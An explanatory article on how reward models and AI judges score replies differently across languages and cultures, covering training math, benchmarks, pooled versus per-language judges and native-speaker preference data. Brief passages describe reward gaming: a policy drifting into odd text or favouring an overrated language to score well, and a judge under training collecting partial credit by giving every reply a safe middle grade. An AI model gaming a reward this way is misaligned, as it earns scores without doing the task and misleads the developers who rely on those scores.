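# Remedies for language and cultural bias in reward models and AI judges

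## How a judge comes to treat languages and cultures differently

Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in two broad stages. They first train it to predict text, then adjust it towards replies that people find helpful, correct and safe. The second stage requires grades for far more replies than people could read, so developers leave most of the grading to other models. A reward model is a network trained on human or AI preferences to score replies. An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare replies in words. The term "learned judge" covers both, and the model trained on their scores is called the policy.

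Developers train and test reward models mainly in English, as Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) point out in *M-REWARDBENCH*. But the policies trained with these reward models also serve people who write in Hindi, Arabic or Swahili, and they can learn the reward models' errors in those languages.

### Learning a score from pairs

The raw material of a reward model is the preference pair: one prompt, two replies, and a label saying which reply is better. Nobody writes down a score. The model has to infer one, and the usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. Call the prompt x, the preferred reply y⁺, the rejected reply y⁻ and the score r. Then

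P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp r(x, y⁺) / [exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)] = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

averaged over all pairs. In words, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, the loss pushes the score of the preferred reply above the score of the rejected one. A pair that the model has the right way round by 3 points costs it about 0.05. The same pair the wrong way round costs about 3.

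The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, states this as a formal proposition. If a reward model adds half a point to everything written in Hindi, its loss on a pair of Hindi replies is the same as it would be without the extra half point, so training on same-language pairs doesn't penalize this bias.

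An AI judge needs no such training. A developer writes a prompt that sets out the judge's role, a rubric (written criteria for each grade) and the format of the answer. The judge may score one reply alone (pointwise judging) or rank two replies side by side (pairwise judging). Its standards come from the rubric and, where the rubric doesn't apply, from what it learned in its own training.

### From scores to a trained model

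The simplest way to use a score is best-of-N, which draws N replies from the policy and keeps the one the judge scores highest. This can be done when answering a user or to produce good examples for further training.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores more directly. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method, the policy writes a group of replies to one prompt and the judge scores them all. Each reply i then receives an advantage:

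advantage of i = (score of i − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

A reply has a positive advantage if it scored above the group mean (*OR Else*, 2026). Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because without it a policy can end up producing strange text that happens to score well. The policy then maximizes its expected score minus β times a measure of how far its reply probabilities have moved, so a larger β keeps it closer to the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, under this penalty, two reward functions lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. If the prompt fixes the language of the reply, a bonus for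 that language is such an amount and doesn't change the best policy.

### Three faults and a tension

"Language bias" lumps together three things that need different repairs.

Ranking errors are wrong verdicts about which reply is better, and a judge may make more of them in Hebrew than in Spanish. A score offset is a constant amount that a judge adds or subtracts because of a reply's language, regardless of the reply's quality. Cultural bias here means applying one culture's standards to everyone. For example, if a person in Tokyo asks how much to tip after dinner, the right answer is nothing, but a judge built on the preferences of American annotators may score "leave 20%" higher, even if the judge's Japanese is flawless.

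The last of these conflicts with the other two. A judge should ignore the language of a reply where the content is the same, but respond to culture where the right answer differs. Cross-lingual consistency, meaning the same verdict on the same content in different languages, suits arithmetic, but enforcing it on the tipping question makes the judge give everyone the American answer. The judge also cannot infer the culture from the language alone, since Spanish is spoken in both Mexico and Spain. A locale, meaning a language as used in one place, is a finer unit than a language.

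### When an offset cancels

A judge's score on a scale of 1 to 5 can be modeled as quality plus an offset for the language. In this example, the offset is 0 for English and +0.5 for Hindi. That size is realistic, since *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) measured shifts of about half a point between languages on identical content.

If a judge scores four Hindi replies of quality 2, 3, 3 and 4 as 2.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the half-point offset does not change their advantages, which are still −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The offset cancels because it raises the group's mean by the same half point and leaves the spread unchanged. Best-of-4 also still picks the right reply.

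Now let two English and two Hindi replies compete in one group.

| Reply | Quality | Score | Advantage from true quality | Advantage from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English A | 4.0 | 4.0 | +1.25 | +0.78 |
| English B | 3.0 | 3.0 | −0.67 | −1.18 |
| Hindi C | 3.7 | 4.2 | +0.67 | +1.18 |
| Hindi D | 2.7 | 3.2 | −1.25 | −0.78 |

Best-of-4 now keeps C, although A is better. GRPO also reinforces C most strongly, which teaches the policy to write in Hindi whenever it has the choice. Responses in different languages compete like this when a policy mixes languages or answers in the wrong one, and when developers pick the best examples from a multilingual pool.

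A pairwise judge can show the same bias without producing a score. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that when judges compare an answer in English with one in the language of the question, some almost always pick the English answer and others almost always pick the other one.

A fixed threshold also fails, even if replies in different languages are never compared with each other. If a judge overrates Hindi, a rule that keeps every reply scoring 4 or more can accept a Hindi reply of quality 3.5 and reject an English reply of quality 3.9. Zhou and colleagues report a case from a safety test in which a reward model ranked two replies correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but scored the worse one −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

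Offsets also vary from judge to judge. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) reports that, on a 100-point scale, GPT-4o graded coding agents' work about 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 did when judging in English, but about 11 points lower when judging in Spanish.

Ranking errors never cancel, because subtracting a constant from every score leaves the order unchanged. If the judge misreads two of the four Hindi replies in the earlier example, so that the best scores 2.5 and the worst 4.5, the best reply gets an advantage of −1.41 and training makes the model less likely to produce it.

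### Measuring the ranking errors

Most of the evidence on ranking comes from two test sets. In both, the judge scores pairs of replies in which one is known to be better, and its accuracy is how often it scores that reply higher. Random guessing would give 50%.

Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench by translating RewardBench, an English test, into 23 languages. It has about 2,870 pairs per language on chat, safety and reasoning, plus a smaller set on translation quality. The team ran the English through Google Translate, had people check the result, and dropped prompts with several errors or with concepts specific to English. Native speakers then judged a sample and agreed with the original label in 94% of cases in Hindi, 95% in Indonesian and 98% in Spanish.

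The 25 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, did worse on average outside English. Performance fell by about 3% on average for prompted language models, and by more than 8% for both reward models trained with a scoring head and models tuned directly on preference pairs, whose own reply probabilities serve as the score. GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in all 23 languages, while a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 79.8% in Spanish to 64.0% in Hebrew.

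A translated test relies on the assumption that the better reply in English is better everywhere, so it misses cases like the tipping question, where that assumption is false. Gureja and colleagues found pairs where speakers of another language reversed the English preference, and they say that the benchmark does not test cultural preferences.

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, objected to wholesale translation for another reason. It leaves translationese, the wording and structure that mark a text as translated, and a judge may react to that instead of to the content. Their test has 4,981 pairs across 18 languages. It still uses some translation, since many of the prompts and the unsafe replies in the safety part began in English, but it is not a wholesale translation of an existing English preference set. It also includes tasks that only make sense within a language, such as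 spotting rhymes or words wrongly mixed in from another language. Twelve judges averaged 68.9% accuracy. In low-resource languages, those with little text or labelled data for training, accuracy was 12.8% lower than in English on the linguistic tasks and 18.4% lower on safety.

Son and colleagues also scored identical content in 122 languages. As languages became scarcer in training data, good replies lost points and bad replies gained them, so both drifted toward the middle of the scale rather than shifting by a constant amount. GRPO would undo a uniform compression of scores, because it divides by the spread of the group, but the average scores drifted partly because the judge invented flaws and merits, which are ranking errors. For example, Prometheus 2, an open judge model, gave a coherent reading test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where it described the question as "disconnected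 from the passage". It gave an incoherent test 1 in English and 5 in Amharic.

Son and colleagues tested whether accuracy on such tests predicts how well a reward model picks answers. They had five reward models pick the best of 32 answers to competition mathematics problems in several languages. A model's rank on MM-Eval tracked its success at picking (R² = 0.85), but its rank on M-RewardBench, a translated test, did not. With five models and one kind of problem, this is suggestive at most, but it is a reason for caution about choosing a reward model by its score on a translated test.

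Newer judges have narrowed the accuracy gap. The reward model and the judge used in *CroCo* (2026) both beat the original M-RewardBench results. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on pairs of replies about images in 25 languages. GPT-5 chose correctly 81.7% of the time in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. Cheaper models were less consistent across languages. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 58.7% in Greek and 51.9% in Kazakh, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Cost matters because a training run may call the judge millions of times.

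### Measuring consistency

A judge can be wrong on a tenth of the cases in each of two languages but on different cases, so equal accuracy does not guarantee equal verdicts. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, therefore measured agreement between languages directly. They gave five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B) parallel versions of the same answers, covering 25 languages in all and five tasks: question answering, mathematics, translation, summarization and dialogue. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict on correctness and, separately, a grade from 1 to 5.

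Their yardstick was Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several raters. Here each language counts as one rater. If P is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over items, and Pₑ is the share one would expect by chance from how common each verdict is, then

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fu and Liu report an average of about 0.3, but averaging their 25 results by model and task gives 0.24 for the yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades. Kappa between English and Telugu verdicts on mathematics was as low as 0.002 for one model.

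Some of these low kappas are less bad than they look. Fu and Liu used only correct reference answers, so a perfect judge would say "correct" every time. When nearly every verdict is the same, chance agreement is so high that even a few disagreements can produce a low kappa. GPT-3.5 called 97.7% of the answers in the question-answering task correct, with a kappa of 0.14. These figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. On translation, Llama 3.3 accepted only 53.6% of the correct answers, with a kappa of 0.15. Its verdicts in two languages therefore matched about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which makes it too unreliable to use as a judge for that task.

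Larger versions of Qwen 2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, were not steadily more consistent in the study, and the 14-billion version beat the largest on translation. Aya Expanse, which its makers tuned for many languages, showed no clear advantage over the general models. This is limited evidence against multilingual training of judges, because Aya Expanse learned to write in many languages, not specifically to grade in them. Asking GPT-4o for an explanation with its grade raised kappa on question answering from 0.25 to 0.32 under a general rubric.

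### How seldom anyone checks

Because these faults are so uneven, a judge needs testing in each language where it is used. To find out whether researchers do this, Doğruöz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, searched a large archive of computational linguistics papers as it stood in November 2025. They found 650 papers that mention AI judges, but only 33 used one to evaluate text in a multilingual or low-resource setting.

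Of those 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or other trusted labels in at least one language. According to the review's paper-by-paper listing, 15 of the 23 did this for every language in which they used the judge, three for some of the languages, and two for English alone, while three did not specify the languages. Of the remaining ten papers, two tested only whether the judge agreed with itself, and eight did not test the judge at all. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, the language where a check was least needed. Another used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified the choice by citing earlier work on how well the model handles many languages.

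Testing a judge in every language can still miss cultural bias. Doğruöz and colleagues note that linguistic competence can be independent of cultural competence. They cite a study of ten Indian languages in which AI judges agreed less with people when answers depended on culturally specific detail.

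## One reward model for all languages or one for each

A developer who needs scores in twenty languages has to decide how many judges to train and on which languages. The four main designs differ in the data they need and the resources required to run them.

### Four designs

The most direct design is to train a separate reward model for each language on preference pairs collected in that language. While the policy trains, a language identifier classifies each reply and sends it to the matching reward model. Identification can fail on short replies, text that mixes languages, and closely related languages such as Hindi and Urdu typed in Latin letters. Storage also grows with the number of languages. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so six take up 96 gigabytes.

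Separate reward models also lack a common scale, because Bradley-Terry training allows each model's scores to be shifted by an arbitrary constant. A developer has to calibrate the models against each other before ranking replies across languages or applying one threshold to every language.

A pooled model is a single reward model trained on preference pairs from all the languages, so it needs no language identifier to choose between models. What it learns from Spanish pairs can help in Italian, but the languages also share the model's limited capacity, so training on one can reduce accuracy in another. The developer still needs pairs in every language and often gets them by translating English ones. Pooling also does not guarantee that scores are comparable across languages. If both responses in each training pair are in the same language, adding a constant to all of one language's scores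 does not change the training loss.

The cheapest option is to train one reward model on English preference pairs and use it for every language. This relies on the base model, the pretrained network that the developer turns into the reward model. If the base model represents a good Korean answer much as it represents a good English one, a preference learned in English should carry over to Korean.

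The middle course is a shared model with a small add-on for each language. The usual add-on is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction for language k:

Wₖ = W + BₖAₖ

Bₖ is a tall, thin matrix and Aₖ a short, wide one, so together they hold far fewer numbers than W. *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (Doddapaneni, Khan et al., 2024) reports experiments in which adapters changed about 5% of the weights. At that size, an 8-billion-parameter model with six adapters takes up about 21 gigabytes, while six separate models would take up 96. The system still has to identify the language to choose the adapter.

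### The case for training in English

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared reward models trained only on English with models trained separately for each of four other languages. They took 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. For each of the five language versions, they trained one reward model from Llama 3.2 3B and another from Qwen 2.5 3B. To test the models, they translated RewardBench into the same four languages.

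The English-trained model beat the model trained on the target language in all eight comparisons. Hong and colleagues report an average gain of 3 to 4 points, but their results by language average 4.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen.

Most of this gain comes from reasoning, one of RewardBench's four categories, which consists of mathematics and computer code. The English-trained models led by an average of 11.7 points in reasoning, compared with 1.5 points across the other three categories. In Chinese chat, they trailed the target-language models by 14 points with Llama and 11 with Qwen. Machine translation can garble code and formulas, so the target-language models may have learned reasoning from damaged examples.

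English's average lead also shrinks with model size, falling to 0.4 points when Hong and colleagues repeat the comparison with Qwen 2.5 7B in an appendix. At that size, the model trained on Spanish did best across the four languages, averaging 77.0% against 76.0% for the model trained on English. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of English as the lingua franca of reward modeling.

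An English-only reward model can beat the alternatives and still be less accurate in another language than in English. The English-trained Llama model scored 90.0% on the English test and 70.2% on the Chinese one.

Hong and colleagues explain the advantage of English by how far training disturbs the base model. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and took the vector of internal activations at the end of each version. Stacked together, the vectors form a matrix with five singular values, σ₁ being the largest, and the statistic of interest is

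f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

The value of f is 1 if the five vectors are identical and 0.2 if they are equally long and at right angles to one another. Training in English changed f the least from its value in the base model, while training in Korean moved it furthest towards 1. The shifts were larger in Llama, where the target-language models also fell further behind. Hong and colleagues conclude that non-English training collapses distinctions that the base model had learned and that judging requires.

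This is a correlation across a few models. The statistic f is also ambiguous because it compares only versions of the same passage. It would be high for a model that has lost information, but also for one that recognizes the five versions as equivalent, as cross-lingual consistency requires. Measuring whether different passages had also become more alike would help distinguish these cases.

Reward models trained on English also helped when used to train a model in other languages. Hong and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B write four replies to each of 10,000 translated prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and tuned Qwen on those pairs. With the English reward model, Qwen's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. The English reward model did better than the target-language one in three languages and tied with it in Chinese. GPT-4o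 decided the winners, so any language bias it has would affect these results.

### What a translated test can hide

The test and the non-English training data in this experiment were both originally in English. Models therefore score well on the test by matching the preferences of English-speaking annotators. The target-language models were also trained on machine translations, while the English model was trained on the originals. The experiment shows that original English data can beat translated Korean data, but not whether it would beat data on Korean speakers' preferences about Korean replies.

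In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) wrote 90 instructions in Korean about Korean knowledge and culture, collected answers from 31 models, and had 15 people grade the answers. They then tested 20 language models as judges. When they adjusted for model size, a model's score on the English RewardBench predicted how well it judged Korean, while its scores on tests of Korean ability predicted almost nothing. Much of the skill of judging therefore seems to carry over between languages, and this finding is not an artifact of translation, since the instructions were written in Korean. But the judges often failed to penalize answers into which people had inserted false information or misrepresentations of Korean culture.

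*M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly what training data in other languages adds. The M-Prometheus models are pooled AI judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, built on Qwen 2.5. Their training data include what the paper calls natively multilingual examples. For these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote instructions directly in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, then answers deserving each grade from 1 to 5, with feedback in English.

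To see what this data contributed, Pombal and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on an English set of graded answers and comparisons, adding different material to the set each time. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks. Its last column covers a best-of-30 test on replies by a smaller Qwen model in French, Chinese and Hindi, and shows how often the chosen reply would beat the smaller model's default reply.

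| Added to the English training data | M-RewardBench (translated) | MM-Eval (mostly not translated) | Best-of-30 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| Three languages, translated | 78.2% | 62.8% | 66.5% |
| Three languages, written directly | 76.9% | 64.8% | 68.7% |
| Five languages, written directly | 77.6% | 66.2% | 66.1% |

On M-RewardBench, English data alone does as well as any other data, and directly written data seems slightly harmful. On MM-Eval, directly written data beats translated data by 2 points. In the best-of-30 test, which is closest to how developers use a judge, every kind of multilingual data beats English alone by 5 to 7 points. A developer who looked only at M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark, would therefore choose the English-only judge, which is the weakest at picking replies.

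In the comparison of translated and directly written data, GPT-4 wrote the English examples that Pombal and colleagues translated, while Claude wrote the others. The difference in results could therefore come from which model wrote the examples.

The choice of base model mattered more for accuracy than any of these additions. With the same English training data, replacing Mistral 7B with Qwen 2.5 7B raised accuracy by 14 points on M-RewardBench and 10 on MM-Eval. EuroLLM 9B and Aya Expanse 8B, both built for many languages, scored between the two. Adding 80,000 examples of graded translations also raised MM-Eval accuracy, from 64.6% to 67.5%, mostly because the judge got better at spotting words from the wrong language.

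### Larger shared judges

Nvidia's Nemotron-Multilingual is a pooled judge with 49 billion parameters. It comes from the *HelpSteer3-Preference* project (2025), which collected human preferences on general questions, science, code and multilingual prompts. It was trained on 40,500 examples in 13 languages and can be compared with an English version trained on 22,400.

*MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) extended pooling to 72 languages. The team began with over 3 million examples from six public datasets, only two of which contain human preferences. The rest cover general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, where an answer or a label is right or wrong. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the examples and wrote out its reasoning, and the team kept an example only if the verdict was correct with both English and target-language instructions and reasoning. They then dropped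 examples that the smaller GPT-OSS-20B judged correctly in all five attempts. They chose 100,000 of the remaining 441,199, favoring the hard ones, and used them, ordered from easiest to hardest, to train Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The filter keeps errors out, but it may also remove the cases that a judge in a low-resource language most needs to learn, because the teacher is more likely to get them wrong.

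The 14-billion-parameter mR3 scores 89.2% on M-RewardBench, nearly the same as Nemotron-Multilingual-49B's 89.0%. On MM-Eval it leads by about 10 points, 86.1% to 76.3%. Anugraha and colleagues appear to have run both models themselves, since they report the spread of Nemotron's scores over five runs and say that results without a spread come from earlier papers. Before their training, Qwen3 14B already scored 84.3% on MM-Eval, so the multilingual data added less than 2 points of that lead.

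Nemotron and mR3 also suit different uses. Anugraha and colleagues used each judge to choose preference pairs for tuning Qwen3-30B-A3B. On open-ended requests in 23 languages, the model's win rate against GPT-4.1 mini rose from 39.1% to 47.0% with Nemotron and to 45.2% with mR3. On a knowledge test in 44 languages, its accuracy rose from 65.0% to 66.1% with Nemotron and to 68.8% with mR3. These results fit the judges' training data, since Nemotron was trained on human preferences and much of mR3's data consists of questions with right answers.

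Their results also allow two comparisons of English-only and pooled training on the same base model. Nemotron's multilingual version beat its English version by 0.8 points on both M-RewardBench and MM-Eval, but lost by 1.2 on a set of Indonesian preferences. mR3 beat R3, an English-only judge also built on Qwen3 14B, by 1.1 points on M-RewardBench and 2.0 on MM-Eval. R3 was trained on only 4,000 examples, so the amount of data may explain part of that difference.

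### Separate and pooled judges compared directly

Two studies used versions of the same data to train AI judges on English only, on each language separately, and on all languages together. The judges had about 8 billion parameters. They read a question and an answer in the target language, along with a rubric in English, then graded the answer from 1 to 5.

Doddapaneni and colleagues covered Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu, with 100,000 machine-translated training examples per language. They measured agreement with the correct grades using weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) covered English, Spanish and Basque in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*. They measured the correlation r with the correct grades, averaged over three base models.

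| Judge | Six languages, mean κ | English, r | Spanish, r | Basque, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on English only | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Trained on the tested language only | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Trained on all languages pooled | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Separate judges merged into one | 0.72 | – | – | – |
| Adapters | 0.72 | – | – | – |

In languages other than English, the English-only judge ranks last among the trained judges in both studies, the reverse of what Hong and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the judges trained on other languages were trained to grade a foreign-language answer against an English rubric, while the English-only judge's training included no such mixture. In Doddapaneni and colleagues' test, the English-only judge's kappa was 0.71 in French but 0.08 in Hindi, while a judge trained only on Bengali reached 0.74 in Hindi. The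 low Hindi score looks more like a failure to handle the mixed format than a poor grasp of Hindi.

The tests may also overstate how well judges trained on translations perform, because the test answers went through the same translation models as the training data before people corrected them. Pombal and colleagues suspect this is why translated data worked better for Doddapaneni and colleagues than in their own experiments. A translated test can therefore favor either English-only training, as in Hong and colleagues' experiment, or training on translations.

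The studies found different effects from pooling. Doddapaneni and colleagues' pooled judge did worse than the separate ones in all six languages, with the same total computing time. Zubiaga and colleagues' pooled judge did better than the separate ones in Spanish and Basque but worse in English. One possible reason for the difference is that English, Spanish and Basque share an alphabet, while Doddapaneni and colleagues' six languages use five scripts and may compete more for the model's capacity.

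Both studies used the same amount of data per language in the separate and pooled designs, so the pooled judge was trained on several times more examples in total. That is the right comparison for a developer who already has data in every language, but one with a fixed number of examples to spread over the languages needs a comparison at equal total size. *Themis* (2026) makes one for reward models that score computer code, and training on all the programming languages beat training on Python alone, Java alone, or the most common languages. This is only an analogy for human languages, because programming languages have much more in common than Telugu and German do.

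Compromises between one shared model and a separate model for each language work well. Merging combines the weights of the six separately trained judges, most simply by averaging them, into one model that needs no language identifier. The merged model matched or beat the separate judges in French and German, but in Telugu it scored 0.64, compared with 0.69 for the separate judge. Adapters reached 0.70 in Telugu, about the same as full training. With 500 test questions per language, a difference of 0.01 means little.

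Research on policies adds some indirect evidence. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang et al., 2024) was an early study of how preference tuning carries over between languages, and *Themis* modeled its experiment on it. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained policies in one language at a time and found that English was often not the best language to transfer from. Two Qwen3 models improved most in Chinese after training in Bengali. Swahili and Telugu gained more from their own data and less from other languages. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) reports that the best choice of training languages depends on the model. Llama did better in English after training on English and Arabic together, while Qwen did best in both languages after training on English alone. These results may not carry over to judges, because writing good replies and grading them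 are different skills.

### When a separate model is worth having

Pooling cannot make up for a base model that is very weak in a language. In *The Language Barrier*, an early study of multilingual RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a pooled reward model on translated safety preferences in ten languages. It chose the better reply 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing, in low-resource ones such as Hausa and Igbo.

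The case for a separate judge is strongest when a better base model exists for the language. In a comparison by Zubiaga and colleagues, using a base model trained further for Basque helped more than using grading examples in Basque. They tuned Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 with that further training, on English grading examples, and it reached a correlation of 0.76 on Basque. The ordinary Llama, tuned on Basque translations of the same examples, reached 0.72.

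A specialized base model does not always help. When Doddapaneni and colleagues tuned Sarvam 2B, a model built for Indian languages, it averaged a kappa of 0.57 on Bengali, Hindi and Telugu, against 0.62 for the general-purpose Gemma 2B. Sarvam 2B had been trained on 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), while Latxa was built on Llama, which had been trained on about 15 trillion.

A separate model could also make sense where a country's speakers have different preferences and have supplied enough preference pairs to show it. But a pooled model could learn the same differences from the language of the text, and a separate Spanish model would still treat Mexico and Spain alike. The experiments above don't show which approach is better, because their correct answers came from English data or from a language model.

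Another option is to prompt a strong general model instead of training a judge. Zubiaga and colleagues also tested their judges on FLASK, a set of human-graded answers that differs from the training data. Tuning the 70-billion-parameter Latxa lowered its correlation with the human grades in Basque from 0.42 to 0.34, while GPT-5.2 reached 0.61 without tuning. For varied tasks, a strong general model may beat every design described here, if the developer can afford to call it for each reply.

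For most other developers, the evidence favors a pooled judge built on the strongest available base model, with adapters for languages where tests show it lags. That evidence is thin. The two direct comparisons of separate and pooled judges cover nine languages, models of about 8 billion parameters and translated data. Both used AI judges that write out a grade. Hong and colleagues trained reward models that output a score directly, the kind common in reinforcement learning, but did not train a pooled one.

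## Collecting preferences from native speakers

Most of the judges compared so far were trained on preferences from English speakers or language models. The direct remedy is to ask native speakers which replies they prefer and train the judge on their answers.

### From recruitment to label

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Meta, is one of the widest collections, with 6,423 pairs of replies and 81,014 annotations in 47 language varieties. These include the Spanish of Spain and of Mexico, and Hindi typed in Latin letters. Annotators graded each reply from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities: fluency, tone, localized tone (whether politeness, humor and phrasing suit the place) or localized factuality (whether the facts are correct for that place).

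The team first wrote prompt templates in English, with gaps for a country, nationality or holiday. One template asks what a guest staying with a local family might do to help prepare for a holiday, and what the tasks symbolize. Native speakers from each region then translated the templates and filled the gaps. Sharing templates makes the questions comparable across varieties, but it also limits them to topics the template writers thought of.

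Having native speakers write the prompts doesn't guarantee local content either. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, searched a collection written by native speakers and found that only 457 of its 14,210 Arabic examples were about culture. Much of the rest wasn't specific to any culture, such as a question about how many hearts an octopus has. To get more cultural questions, they asked international students from Chinese, Arab and Japanese backgrounds to find forum posts about culture shock and write questions based on them.

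MENLO collected pairs of replies written by GPT-4o and versions of Llama 4 and Gemini 1.5, and at least three people graded each pair. An outside vendor recruited annotators from the relevant regions where possible, verified their identity and location, and required a certificate of fluency. The team also hired an expert for each of 43 languages, after a half-hour interview, and compared the experts' grades with those of the vendor's annotators. Annotators had to score 80% on practice tests or retrain. The tests used English examples, so they checked whether annotators understood the guidelines but not how well they judged their own language.

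In a pilot, team members who spoke Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian couldn't agree about localized tone, so they rewrote the guidelines around things an annotator can look for. A helpful tone, for instance, requires both practical help and emotional support. Across the five languages, the share of paired ratings for localized tone that were within one grade of each other rose from 75% to 84%, although in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%.

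Whitehouse and colleagues summarize agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same reply, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha is interpreted like kappa, but it also allows for missing ratings and can treat a gap of three grades as worse than a gap of one. The overall alpha is 0.84, and the average for every variety is between 0.79 and 0.85.

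This agreement is weaker than it sounds. Across the full dataset, one in five paired ratings differed by two grades or more. Given the spread of the grades, an alpha based on squared differences should be nearer 0.7. The untrained Qwen3-4B also reached an alpha of 0.84 with the human labels when it graded replies in pairs, yet it got the preference right only 57% of the time. A high alpha here mostly shows that raters can tell good replies from bad ones across the whole dataset, but a judge also has to learn which of two fairly similar replies is better.

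### What the labels taught a judge

Whitehouse and colleagues used about 4,700 pairs for training and the rest for testing. Their judge reads both replies and grades each one, and comparing the grades gives a win, a loss or a tie. With three possible outcomes, random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

They trained the judge by reinforcement learning. It earned 1 point for each reply it graded exactly as the human did, half a point for each grade that was off by one, and 1 more point for putting the two replies in the right order. If the human grades are 4 and 2, a judge that answers 5 and 2 earns 2.5 points, while one that answers 3 and 3 earns 1. When they kept the partial credit but removed the point for order, accuracy dropped to 51.5%, below the untrained model, probably because a judge can collect half points by giving every reply a safe grade.

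Training with the full reward raised Qwen3-4B's preference accuracy from 57.1% to 60.0%, slightly above the 59.2% that GPT-4.1 scored without this training. It raised the larger Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 56.3% to 62.6%. Qwen's accuracy fell to 53.7% when it was trained to copy the grades without reasoning first.

That is a modest gain from 81,014 annotations, and it varied with the quality being judged. Qwen's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 67.5% on localized tone but fell from 42.9% to 38.9% on localized factuality. A label shows which reply a local person trusted, but it doesn't supply the facts about a local holiday or dish that a small model lacks. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving the judge a search tool for questions that depend on such facts.

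Training on the English examples alone left Qwen at 56.5%, which is 0.7 points below its untrained score and within sampling error. This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues' results, but they used a translated test, whereas MENLO's prompts are about particular places. English also accounts for only four of the 47 varieties, so Qwen was trained on about a twelfth of the data. The experiment shows that a few hundred English pairs didn't help, but not how the same number of pairs in other languages would have done.

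Accuracy after training on all varieties ranged from 82.1% in Turkish (32 of 39 test pairs) to 37.9% in Bangladeshi Bengali (11 of 29). A gap that wide is unlikely to be luck, but smaller ones could be, because each variety has only 29 to 39 test pairs. The 15-point fall in the Spanish of Spain, for example, is a difference of six pairs. Accuracy also doesn't follow the amount of text available in a language, since American English was near the bottom at 40.6%.

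Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on Egyptian Arabic written in Latin letters rose from 28% to 94% when it learned to copy annotators' grades. This suggests a problem with the labels, because the model may only have picked up a pattern in how annotators graded that variety, such as often giving both replies the same grade.

### Giving annotators a real choice

A preference pair only shows what an annotator prefers among the ways its two replies differ. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss and both replies offer secular comfort, the label can't show that the annotator would have preferred a religious reply, and recruiting more native speakers doesn't solve this.

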